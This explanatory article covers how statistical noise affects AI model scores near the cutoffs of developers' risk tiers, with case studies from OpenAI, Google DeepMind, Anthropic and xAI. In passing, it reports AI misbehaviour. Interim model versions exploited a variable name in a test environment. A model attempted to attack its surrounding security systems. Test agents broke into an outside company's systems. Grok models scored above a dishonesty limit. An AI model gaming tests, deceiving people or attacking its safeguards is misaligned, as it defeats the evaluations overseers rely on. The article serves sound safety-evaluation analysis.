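# Borderline scores near risk tier cutoffs in AI model evaluations

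## Risk tiers and the scores that assign them

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers. They use the results to place the model in a risk tier, one of a few levels, each with its own required safeguards. Often the higher tier begins at a set score on a particular test, called the cutoff.

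A model that takes the same test twice will rarely get exactly the same score, and different questions on the same subject would also change it. Suppose a test has 200 tasks and a cutoff of 50%, and one model solves 99 tasks while another solves 101. This difference is too small to show which model is more dangerous, and a rerun could easily reverse their order. But a developer who applies the cutoff strictly will give the second model heavier safeguards than the first. Both scores are borderline, meaning that their distance from the cutoff is small compared with their uncertainty. How a developer should handle a borderline score depends on what the tiers are for and where the cutoffs come from.

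### From threat to safeguard

Developers set out their tiers in safety frameworks, an idea that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, introduced in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines the frameworks as protocols that leading AI companies adopt to keep the risks of their models at an acceptable level. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023. Before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, METR had counted twelve developers with frameworks. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* they have since served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

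OpenAI's handling of biology shows the steps that lead from a threat to a safeguard. OpenAI starts with the threat that someone could use a model to create a new pathogen as deadly and contagious as the worst known ones. It then turns the threat into a capability threshold, a written description of what a model would have to be able to do. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the top threshold for biology at a model that can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or one that can carry out the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat with tools and no human help.

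No one can safely test that directly, so OpenAI tests a related ability. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on tests and safeguards released with the model, includes a task in which the model predicts how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve. The score is a negative log-likelihood, which falls as the model gives more probability to the changes that happened, so a lower score means a more capable model. OpenAI set the cutoff at 9.40. Astra scored 13.13, and a version without the usual refusals scored 12.58, so neither crossed it.

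After a model is scored, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the scores and other evidence and recommends whether to treat the tier's threshold as crossed. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation. If a model reached the top tier for biology, OpenAI's rules would require it to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

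### The tiers of three developers

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, weighs the alternatives to setting thresholds by capability. Training compute is easy to measure but predicts danger poorly, because small models can be harmful and large ones benign. A direct limit on risk would be closer to what matters. Aviation regulators set such limits, for example on the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have long flight records and well-understood failures, and AI has neither. Most frameworks use capability thresholds as a compromise between these options.

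The current wording at three large developers comes from version 2 of OpenAI's framework, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's text is the oldest, from April 2025, but OpenAI still used it to judge Astra in September 2026.

| Danger | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
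|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | **High:** real help for novices in making known threats. **Critical:** an expert can make a dangerous new one, or the model does the whole job itself | **Tracked level:** help for actors with low to medium resources, with a material risk of significant harm. **Critical level:** such help adds expected harm on a severe scale | **Non-novel weapons:** significant help for people with basic technical training. **Novel weapons:** the model can stand in for the rare experts such a weapon would need |
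| Cyberattack | **High:** automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws. **Critical:** exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided, or runs novel attacks from a broad goal | **Critical level:** enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | No separate threshold |
| AI research | **High:** as good as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher. **Critical:** fully automated research, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | **Acceleration:** AI progress well above historical rates. **Automation:** can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities, at similar cost | Can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly through automation |

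The companies don't all set thresholds for the same risks. A model with strong hacking skills can reach OpenAI's top tier, as Astra did, but Anthropic's table has no cyber threshold. Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that could sabotage the work of organisations that rely on them, and Google DeepMind has levels for manipulation and stealth.

Developers also attach different safeguards to their tiers. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before the outside release of a High model, and requires safeguards during development as well for a Critical one. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each critical capability level, with the strictest for the full automation of AI research. Anthropic used to tie each future capability level to a fixed list of controls, but now prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue about the risk.

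### Numbers as stand-ins for words

These thresholds are defined almost entirely in words, and much of the wording is a matter of degree, such as "meaningful", "significantly" and "many". The few numbers refer to real-world changes, not test scores. For example, a company would have to estimate a doubling of the pace of AI progress from its own history, since no benchmark measures it.

In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum still considered it an open question how to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will determine this. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds to warn that a model is approaching a critical level, but these can rest on expert opinion as well as on scores. OpenAI comes closest to a numerical rule, because its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", levels of performance fixed in advance as signs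 that a model *may* have reached a tier. If a model stays on the safe side of them, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it is below the tier and recommend nothing further. The group can also ask for deeper study, and the final determination reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

A cutoff is therefore a proxy that the developer chooses, and OpenAI is unusually open in the Astra system card about how it did so. For the virus task, it started from a simple statistical predictor that used recurring mutations, held several rounds of internal discussion and surveyed 14 outside experts. It calls the resulting cutoff of 9.40 preliminary and describes setting it as "difficult". There is no reason to think that anything in the world changes at that score, and a second panel of experts might well have put the cutoff elsewhere, yet models scoring 9.35 and 9.45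 would fall on different sides of it.

A borderline score can also stop mattering because the developer retires the test. OpenAI had earlier set a cutoff of 30% on a test of predicting which proteins bind, and a cutoff of a 90% win rate against a free design tool on a test of designing DNA sequences. It based both on a survey of 20 experts and its own staff's judgement. Astra scored 0.0% on the first and 11.27% on the second, far below both cutoffs, but OpenAI still retired both tests. In the protein test, some interim versions of the model had inferred from a variable name in the test environment that each question had exactly one right answer. The DNA test scored designs against another model's predictions rather than real binding, so a higher score might only have meant a closer imitation of that model's mistakes.

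No single cutoff determined OpenAI's decision to place Astra in its top cyber tier. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of those flaws in training. OpenAI's own experts then watched Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system without their guidance. Irregular, an outside security lab, saw successful attacks on real products but none on fully hardened targets. OpenAI had to judge whether this evidence met the tier's threshold, which refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems".

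### Capability cutoffs and acceptance limits

Frameworks also include acceptance limits, which are easy to confuse with capability cutoffs. An acceptance limit caps how often something bad may happen, such as a model helping with a forbidden request or a safeguard failing under attack. A developer can release a model that crosses a capability cutoff after adding more safeguards, but must bring the rate down before releasing a model that exceeds an acceptance limit.

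OpenAI's framework provides for such limits by having staff choose, for every safeguard, a measure of how well it works and an "efficacy threshold" for it to meet. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports such measurements. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted the model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task, Sol tried in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI printed no pass mark beside either figure. Google DeepMind states its limit in words, as a residual risk that the company judges to be at an "acceptable level".

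The arithmetic of a borderline score is much the same for capability cutoffs and acceptance limits, since in both cases the developer compares an uncertain number with a fixed line. A developer over an acceptance limit can retrain the model or add a filter, and the next measurement is then of a changed system whose true failure rate may have fallen. But if a model scores just over a capability cutoff and the developer simply runs the test again, it is measuring the same ability a second time. OpenAI assesses the safeguards for a tier after deciding that a model belongs there, so a model that scores below the capability cutoff by luck may never face the acceptance limits that would have applied to it.

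### What each mistake costs

Misclassification means placing a model in a different tier from the one its true score would give. If the tier is too low, the developer releases a dangerous model with protections meant for a weaker one. The potential harms are large. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and it reserves its tiers for dangers that strike at once or have no feasible remedy. A developer can't always correct the mistake later, because moving the model up a tier doesn't affect a copy that has already been stolen. Google DeepMind points out that anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, may be able to remove its safeguards.

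In 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI accidentally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards already on its public products would have prevented the break-in. The accident gives some idea of what under-protection looks like, though it did not involve a score falling on the wrong side of a cutoff.

Placing a model in too high a tier delays work, uses computing power and restricts legitimate use. Astra illustrates the burdens of the top tier, although OpenAI thinks it placed the model correctly. A model put there by mistake would carry the same burdens for much less benefit. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out the Critical tier and was pausing all internal work with Astra that fell short of stricter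 security rules. Eleven days later, a significant number of those workloads were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, and it put the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. The tier did not cause all of the delay, since the Hugging Face break-in had already led OpenAI to stop some training for two weeks.

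The restrictions on Astra also affected customers. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes block legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious link to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would keep some agencies and businesses from fixing their own security weaknesses. An over-cautious tier can therefore leave systems open to attack. Google DeepMind makes a similar trade-off when it recommends only moderate security for models that reach its cyber level, arguing that automated defences will help and that stricter measures would hold back innovation too much. Anthropic also worries that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

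An unnecessary safeguard burdens the developer and its customers, who notice it immediately, while a missing one mostly harms outsiders and may go unnoticed until someone exploits the gap. A company that decided borderline cases by the problems it could see would therefore tend to choose the lower tier.

A developer with a borderline score has six main options. It can apply the cutoff as written, however close the score is. It can round up, giving the model the higher tier's safeguards whenever it cannot show that the lower tier is right. It can test again, with more questions or more runs, until it is certain enough which side of the cutoff the model is on. It can keep a safety margin by acting before the score reaches the cutoff. It can make a tier harder to leave than to enter, so that a small drop in the score does not remove a model's safeguards. Or it can treat the score as one piece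 of evidence among several and leave the decision to judgement.

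## How often noise puts a model in the wrong tier

All six options deal with chance error, so their merits depend partly on how often chance puts a model on the wrong side of a cutoff. That frequency depends on the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a measured score, and on the distance between the cutoff and the model's true score. The true score is the share of tasks the model would solve on average if the developer could give it endless tasks of the same kind.

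### Where chance error comes from

A developer measuring how well a model finds software flaws might test it on a sample of 40 flaws out of thousands, and a different 40 would have been slightly easier or harder for the model. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that each answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Even if each model would repeat its answers exactly on a rerun, this gap isn't good evidence that the second model is better, because the random draw of questions alone gives the number of correct answers a standard deviation of about 5.

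Models also generate their answers partly at random, so the same model may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the answers are, but setting it to zero doesn't make runs identical. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) attribute the remaining variation to details of the computation, such as rounding and how servers batch requests. They studied agents, models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and the agent could then follow a quite different strategy.

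The grader also adds some error, especially when it is another model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used one model to grade the answers of 18 others and a second model to review the failures. The reviewer flagged about 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly right, or roughly 0.3% of all answers. These were simple questions with definite answers, though, and a long laboratory protocol is harder to grade.

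An agent's score also depends on its environment. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists several factors: slow or unstable outside services, limits on how often an agent may call them, and rules for retries and time limits. In that paper's experiments, any run that took longer than 120 seconds counted as a wrong answer. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (2026) reports a gap of 6 percentage points on one coding test between the setups with the most and least computing resources. If a developer always uses the same setup, an effect like this shifts the scores by a constant amount, which more data cannot remove. The same is true of faulty tasks, which make up about 30% of a well-known coding test, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

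### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the standard formulas for chance error together for tests of language models. If a model solves a share p of n unrelated tasks, each scored right or wrong, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that solves 45% of 40 tasks, the standard error is 7.9 percentage points. With 400 tasks it is 2.5 points, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. For tests with graded scores, such as the negative log-likelihood in OpenAI's virus task, the variance of the scores across questions replaces p(1 − p).

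The formula assumes that each task is a separate draw, but test designers often write several questions about one passage of text, or several tasks about one piece of software. A model that misunderstands the passage will tend to miss all of its questions, so ten such questions give the developer less information than ten unrelated ones. For each pair of questions in the same group, Miller's correction, called a clustered standard error, adds to the variance when the model tends to do well or badly on both. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the corrected standard error was 1.34 points and the uncorrected one 0.44.

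A simpler formula is useful for planning. If each group has m questions, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked this against real results, including those from a test that creates many versions of a school maths problem by changing the details in a template. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. With ten versions of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, which gives a factor of about 7.7, so the 100 related problems gave about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. An analyst who ignored the grouping would have computed nearly the same 95% confidence interval in both cases, but in the second it contained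 the true value only about half the time.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix 500 real software problems from 12 projects. The standard deviation was 7.1 points with 40 tasks picked at random and 9.0 points with 40 tasks from two projects.

A developer can't always estimate the correction from the test itself. With only two projects, the developer has almost nothing to compare, and when Qiu calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole projects, they contained the true value just 53% of the time. Qiu did better by estimating ρ from other systems' past results on the same test. Ten earlier systems were enough to predict the growth in error to within about 3% for a typical new system, provided the tasks came from at least two projects. A developer could use its own earlier models in the same way, although ρ varied a lot between individual systems.

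### What reruns can and cannot remove

When a score looks uncertain, the obvious remedy is to run the test again. How far this helps depends on how the variance divides into a question part and a run part. The question part exists because some questions are harder for the model than others, so the average depends on which ones the developer happened to choose. The run part exists because the model's result on any given question varies from run to run. With n questions and K runs of each, Miller's formula becomes

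variance of the score = (question part + run part / K) / n

Adding questions reduces both the variance from the choice of questions and the variance between runs, while rerunning the same questions reduces only the variance between runs. Miller gives an example where the model's chances of solving the questions are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The question variance is then 1/12 and the run variance is 1/6. Running every question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

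Suppose a developer in this position can run at most 400 attempts. If it gives the model 400 different tasks once each, the standard error is 2.5 points. If it gives the model 40 tasks ten times each, the standard error is 5.0 points, and rerunning those 40 tasks more times could not bring it below about 4.6. Mustahsan and colleagues also conclude that, for any fixed number of attempts, a developer should use as many different tasks as it has before repeating any.

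Evaluators can easily mistake 40 tasks run ten times each for 400 separate results. The simple formula then gives 2.5 points, half the correct figure. Miller warns against pooling answers this way, but Mustahsan and colleagues give a pooled formula for the confidence interval in the same paper that sets out the correct split. A developer who used the pooled formula would think a borderline score was clearly on one side of the cutoff when it wasn't.

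Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make a test less noisy, because this can move variance between runs, which reruns can reduce, into variance between questions, which they can't. It also changes the behavior being measured. Bjarnason and colleagues found that a coding model called DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the SWE-bench tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, with the same spread between runs at both settings. On a test for dangerous abilities, such a change would make the model look safer than it is without making the score steadier.

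The standard error should include both the question part and the run part, because risk tiers concern abilities in the world and the tasks only sample those abilities. Run-to-run variance would be the only chance error if the cutoff concerned only whether a model could solve these particular 40 tasks. Wang finds that the run part is usually larger, but that result is for comparisons between two models on the same questions. A hard set of questions lowers both models' scores, so much of its effect drops out of the difference. The effect remains when a developer compares one model with a fixed number, unless the developer derived that number from another system's score on the same questions.

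### How much agents vary between runs

The largest set of repeated runs comes from Bjarnason and colleagues, who collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. They tested three models with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools) at two temperatures, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. If a tier cutoff fell between a combination's best and worst scores, a single run could have put the model in either tier.

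Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how much reruns could help. Qwen3-32B solved 23.9% of the tasks on average with one of the scaffolds. For a single run on 500 tasks, the simple formula gives a standard error of 1.9 points, while the standard deviation between the ten runs was 1.4 points. Since variances add, the draw of tasks contributes a standard deviation of 1.3 points, about the same as the variation between runs. A stronger combination of model and scaffold, using Devstral-2, solved 63.5%. Its standard error was 2.2 points and the standard deviation between its runs was only 1.1, so about three quarters of the variance came from the choice of tasks.

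Mustahsan and colleagues saw a similar difference between a weaker and a stronger model on the hardest level of GAIA, a test that requires tools and many steps of reasoning. They gave each model every question 64 times. GPT-4o got 6.6% right, and differences between reruns of the same question accounted for about 70% of the variance in its results. GPT-5 got 44.2% right, and reruns accounted for about 37%. Both models are now old, but if newer ones are more consistent, reruns will do even less to reduce the uncertainty in their borderline scores.

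Scores on single tasks can vary far more between runs than scores on whole tests. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) gives agents office work in real business software and resets the software to the same state before each run. On one expense reimbursement task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Swings like this have little effect on an average over hundreds of tasks, but they can change the result when a developer's evidence consists of a few long tasks, such as complete attacks on a network.

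Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, had agents find and operate specialist scientific models, such as one that estimates the distance of galaxies from images. For each of four tasks, they tried 432 combinations of instructions, time limits and other settings, five times each. In 42% of the combinations, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. The share was 18% for answering multiple-choice questions about astronomy and 72% for predicting how RNA folds. The time limits of 5 to 20 minutes probably raised these percentages, since an agent that makes one mistake may have no time to recover. Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that a reliable comparison of two setups takes about five runs of each.

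Because results vary between runs, a model's tier can also depend on how the developer counts success. With its better scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a single try, 52.9% at least once in five tries, and 15.5% on all five. Against a 50% cutoff, the agent would be slightly over if one success in five tries were enough, and far under by the other two counts. An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success, so counting the best of several tries may suit a test of dangerous ability. A safeguard has to work every time, so requiring success on every try is more relevant to acceptance limits.

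Kelly and colleagues built a test of 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in 136 families of four closely related versions. Its main measure is a strict count, which credits a model with a family only if it answers all four versions correctly four times each. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 86% on the strict count. This scoring rule magnifies small differences. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the strict count.

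The strict score is also noisier than the single-try score. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the 95% interval was 4.3 points either side of the strict score and 1.5 points either side of the single-try score. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 7.6 and 2.6 points. A developer that set an acceptance limit on perfect consistency would therefore need a larger test to measure it as precisely as the single-try score.

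Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict count came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions it got right only sometimes. GPT-6.2 Astra was unusually consistent, answering 97.9% of the questions correctly at least once in four tries and 97.5% correctly all four times. Nearly all of its errors were on the same few questions, so rerunning the test would hardly have changed its score.

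### Intervals for small tests

The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Specialised tests are often too small for this approximation to work well. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests with known true rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller tests. The bootstrap, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the test's own results, also gave intervals that were too narrow.

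The interval formula is least reliable near 0% and 100%. Suppose a safeguard withstands all 40 attacks in a test. The estimated failure rate is zero, so p(1 − p) is also zero and the interval has no width, which would mean that 40 attempts are enough to prove the safeguard never fails.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements and discuss a third:

- **The Wilson interval** tries out every possible true rate. For each one, it uses the standard error that this rate would imply, and it keeps the rate if the observed score is within 1.96 of those standard errors. After no failures in 40 attempts, it runs from 0% to 8.8%.
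- **The exact interval**, named after Clopper and Pearson, does without the bell curve. It excludes a true rate only if a result at least as far out in the observed direction would have less than a 2.5% chance. This guarantees coverage of at least 95%, but usually makes the interval wider than necessary. Here it also ends at 8.8%.
- **The Bayesian interval** starts by treating all true rates as equally likely and updates on the results. With s successes in n tries, the outcome is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + n − s, and the middle 95% of it forms the interval. After no failures in 40 attempts, the upper end is 8.6%.

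The simulations somewhat favored the Bayesian method because they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that it assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, its coverage was generally still at least as good as the usual interval's. They found its advantage was greatest for small tests with related questions, where a Bayesian model that accounted for how the questions were grouped was the only method they tried that gave the right coverage at every test size.

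For a borderline score in the middle of the scale, the choice of interval makes little difference. If a model solves 18 of 40 tasks, the usual interval runs from 30% to 60% and the Wilson interval from 31% to 60%. A cutoff of 50% falls well inside both. The choice matters more for capability cutoffs near the ends of the scale and for acceptance limits, since a developer wants failures to be rare and will often see none in a small test.

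### From distance to misclassification

An interval expresses how uncertain a score is, but a developer also needs to know how often its rule will go wrong. Suppose a model's true success rate is t and the cutoff is c, with t below c. The measured score is t plus a chance error, and the developer puts the model in too high a tier if this error is at least c − t. When the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of that depends only on the distance divided by the standard error:

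chance of misclassification ≈ Φ(−|t − c| / SE)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The same formula applies when a model's true rate is above the cutoff but its score falls below it by chance. The table gives the distances in percentage points for two test sizes, assuming unrelated tasks, one run and a cutoff near 50%.

| Distance from the cutoff, in standard errors | Chance of misclassification | Distance with 40 tasks | Distance with 400 tasks |
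|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 0.5 | 31% | 4.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 1 | 16% | 7.9 points | 2.5 points |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.8 points | 5.0 points |
| 3 | 0.1% | 23.7 points | 7.5 points |

A model with a true success rate of 45% can reach a 50% cutoff by chance. On a test of 40 tasks, it has to solve at least 20. The chance of this is 31.6% under the binomial distribution, which gives the exact probabilities for a count of successes. On a test of 400 tasks, it has to solve at least 200, and the chance falls to 2.5%. The bell-curve formula gives 26% and 2.2%. Its estimate for the small test is too low mainly because it treats the score as continuous, although a model can only solve a whole number of tasks.

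Even the treatment of ties matters on a test this short. The model solves exactly 20 of the 40 tasks about 10% of the time, so requiring a score above 50%, rather than at least 50%, would reduce the chance of misclassification from 32% to 21%. Counting ties as crossing the cutoff is more cautious, but it would still put a model with a true rate of 55% in too low a tier 21% of the time.

These figures assume 400 unrelated tasks. If the developer had written them in groups of five, with a ρ of 0.5 within each group, the variance would triple, the standard error would rise from 2.5 to 4.3 points, and the chance of misclassification would be about 12%. If the developer had instead run the original 40 tasks ten times each, the chance would be roughly 16% under Miller's assumption about how difficulty varies.

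A larger test narrows the range of true scores for which misclassification is likely, but never removes that range. For a model with a true rate of 49%, bringing the chance of misclassification down to 5% would take about 6,800 tasks. For a model whose true rate is exactly at the cutoff, no number of tasks is enough. Its chance of scoring at or above the cutoff is 56% with 40 tasks and 52% with 400, and approaches 50% as the test grows. The chance is above 50% because a score exactly at the cutoff counts as reaching it.

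Factories have the same problem when they approve parts. Their inspectors commonly use an index called Cpk, which measures how well a production process stays within its tolerances, and approve the process if the index is at least 1.33. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, prove that the chance of approval for large samples depends only on the distance to the cutoff divided by the standard error, and approaches one half at the cutoff. The proof requires the estimate to follow a bell curve in large samples, as a success rate on unrelated tasks also does. It doesn't cover a process centred exactly between its two limits, where the index behaves irregularly.

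Jiang and Yang then simulated approvals for various sample sizes. Once they rescaled the distances by the standard error, the curves for the different sizes nearly matched each other and the theory. With 32 measurements, a common number in practice, a process within 0.05 of the cutoff had more than a 30% chance of getting the wrong verdict.

They also looked at how often real products come this close to a cutoff. They had 32 measurements for each of 880 dimensions of manufactured parts, and they resampled each set 5,000 times to see how often the verdict would change. For most dimensions it almost never did, but for 7.8% of them the less common verdict came up in more than 20% of the resamples, and for 4.8% it came up in more than 30%.

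There is no comparable count for AI models, and the factory percentages may not apply to them. A factory can aim well above the cutoff, whereas AI developers keep making their models more capable. If scores rise in small steps from one model to the next, some model will probably score close to each cutoff.

The calculations so far start from a known true rate, but a developer knows only the score. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing*, estimate the chance that the true value is on the other side of the cutoff from the measured one. Their basic formula again divides the distance from the cutoff by the standard error, but uses the measured value in place of the true one. The estimate requires an assumption about which true values were plausible before the test. If all true rates are equally likely beforehand,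 a model that solves 18 of 40 tasks has about a 27% chance of a true rate of 50% or more. A developer whose previous model already scored 48% on a much larger test would have reason to put that chance higher.

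## The case for applying the cutoff as written

The simplest way to treat a borderline score is to ignore how close it is to the cutoff. The developer acts on which side of the cutoff the measured score falls, whether the gap is 30 points or a tenth of a point. This rule is often wrong near the cutoff, and the main reason to accept its errors is that most alternatives let the developer make a choice after seeing the score.

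### Deciding before the score is known

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 100 km/h, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a safe speed. The standard fits individual cases better, since 100 km/h is too fast in fog and needlessly slow on an empty motorway, but a driver can't be sure beforehand what a court will consider safe. Safety frameworks raise the same choice. People in the field often call them if-then commitments, because the developer promises certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of danger. A strict cutoff makes that condition a rule.

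A developer usually writes its framework when no product depends on the wording. By the time it has a score, it may also have a launch date and waiting customers, and the people who interpret the score work for the company that would pay for heavier safeguards. Chance error raises scores about as often as it lowers them, but errors in discretionary decisions are more likely to lean in one direction. If a committee re-examines only the unwelcome scores, its errors will mostly favor the lower tier, even if each decision looks reasonable by itself.

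Statistical reasoning also supports applying the cutoff as written. If the developer knows nothing about a model except its score, a score above the cutoff means that the true score is more likely to be above the cutoff than below it. If the two kinds of misclassification are also equally harmful, no other rule would do better on average. They are rarely equally harmful, but the developer can allow for that when it chooses the cutoff instead of reopening the question after every test.

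A fixed cutoff also helps engineers plan, because they can track how close interim versions of a model are to it and build the next tier's safeguards in time. It treats developers equally too, at least where they share a test and a cutoff, because a well-connected company can't negotiate a more lenient reading of the same score. Each company currently writes its own framework, so this advantage would mostly come from a shared cutoff set by a regulator or an industry standard.

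Outsiders can check a number more easily than a description. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses what the frameworks commit companies to do, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. To check whether a score crosses a numerical limit, a reader needs only the two numbers. Easy checking matters more now that laws refer to the frameworks.

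OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium risk overall because of one result barely over a cutoff. Its framework at the time had four tiers, from low to critical, and a model's overall rating was the highest it received in any category. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI measured how much the model's articles and chatbots changed people's opinions on political topics, and compared them with articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive than the writers overall, but it did better in three of twelve cases. Under thresholds OpenAI had registered in advance, this put text persuasion "marginally" into the medium tier, while the other three categories were low.

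A committee free to weigh the evidence could easily have settled on a low rating. But the stricter rating had little effect on OpenAI, because its rules allowed it to release models rated medium. The rating is therefore weak evidence of how the company would have treated a result just over a cutoff that blocked a launch.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI, the company led by Elon Musk that makes the Grok models, did set a line that could block a launch. At first it had no firm numbers. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February of that year, contained placeholders such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" for a virology test on which the best language models had already scored 35.4%. In August, xAI (2025) published its *Risk Management Framework*. The new version had two acceptance limits for deploying a model. One required the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.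 The other required "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

MASK is a public test of whether models say what they believe when pressured to lie. Testers put the model in a situation where a lie would be useful, then ask about the same fact in a neutral setting and compare the two answers. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a potential visitor asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it.

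xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which bears the same date as the framework, reported a rate of 0.43. xAI then published scores for three more models in xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). None of the four cards mentions the limit or gives a confidence interval. The intervals below come from the usual formula, with 1,000 unrelated questions and one run.

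| Date (2025) | Model | Dishonesty rate | 95% interval | Distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Grok 4 | 43% | 40% to 46% | 4.5 standard errors below |
| 26 August | Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | 69% to 75% | 15 above |
| 19 September | Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | 44% to 50% | 1.9 below |
| 19 September | Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | 60% to 66% | 8.5 above |
| 17 November | Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 49% | 46% to 52% | 0.6 below |
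| 17 November | Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 46% | 43% to 49% | 2.5 below |

Grok 4.1 with reasoning has a clearly borderline score. The standard error is about 1.6 points, and the limit of one half lies well inside the interval around the score. If all true rates were equally likely before the test, there is about a 26% chance that the model's true rate was at or above the limit. xAI rounded the score to two decimals, so that chance could be from 17% to 38%. If the test questions are related to each other, the interval would be wider.

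Under a strict reading, Grok 4.1 passed, regardless of the uncertainty in its score. The wording gives some support for ignoring the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions, because xAI set its limit on the rate "on MASK", a fixed set of questions, and did not mention a true rate over all possible questions. Run-to-run variance alone would still leave the result in doubt. If the model's chances of lying on each question were spread evenly from 0 to 1, as in Miller's example, a second run of the same 1,000 questions would have roughly a 29% chance of reaching the limit.

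### Two scores well over the limit

Grok 4 Fast without reasoning and Grok Code Fast 1 both scored many standard errors over the limit, so chance error can't explain their results. xAI released both models.

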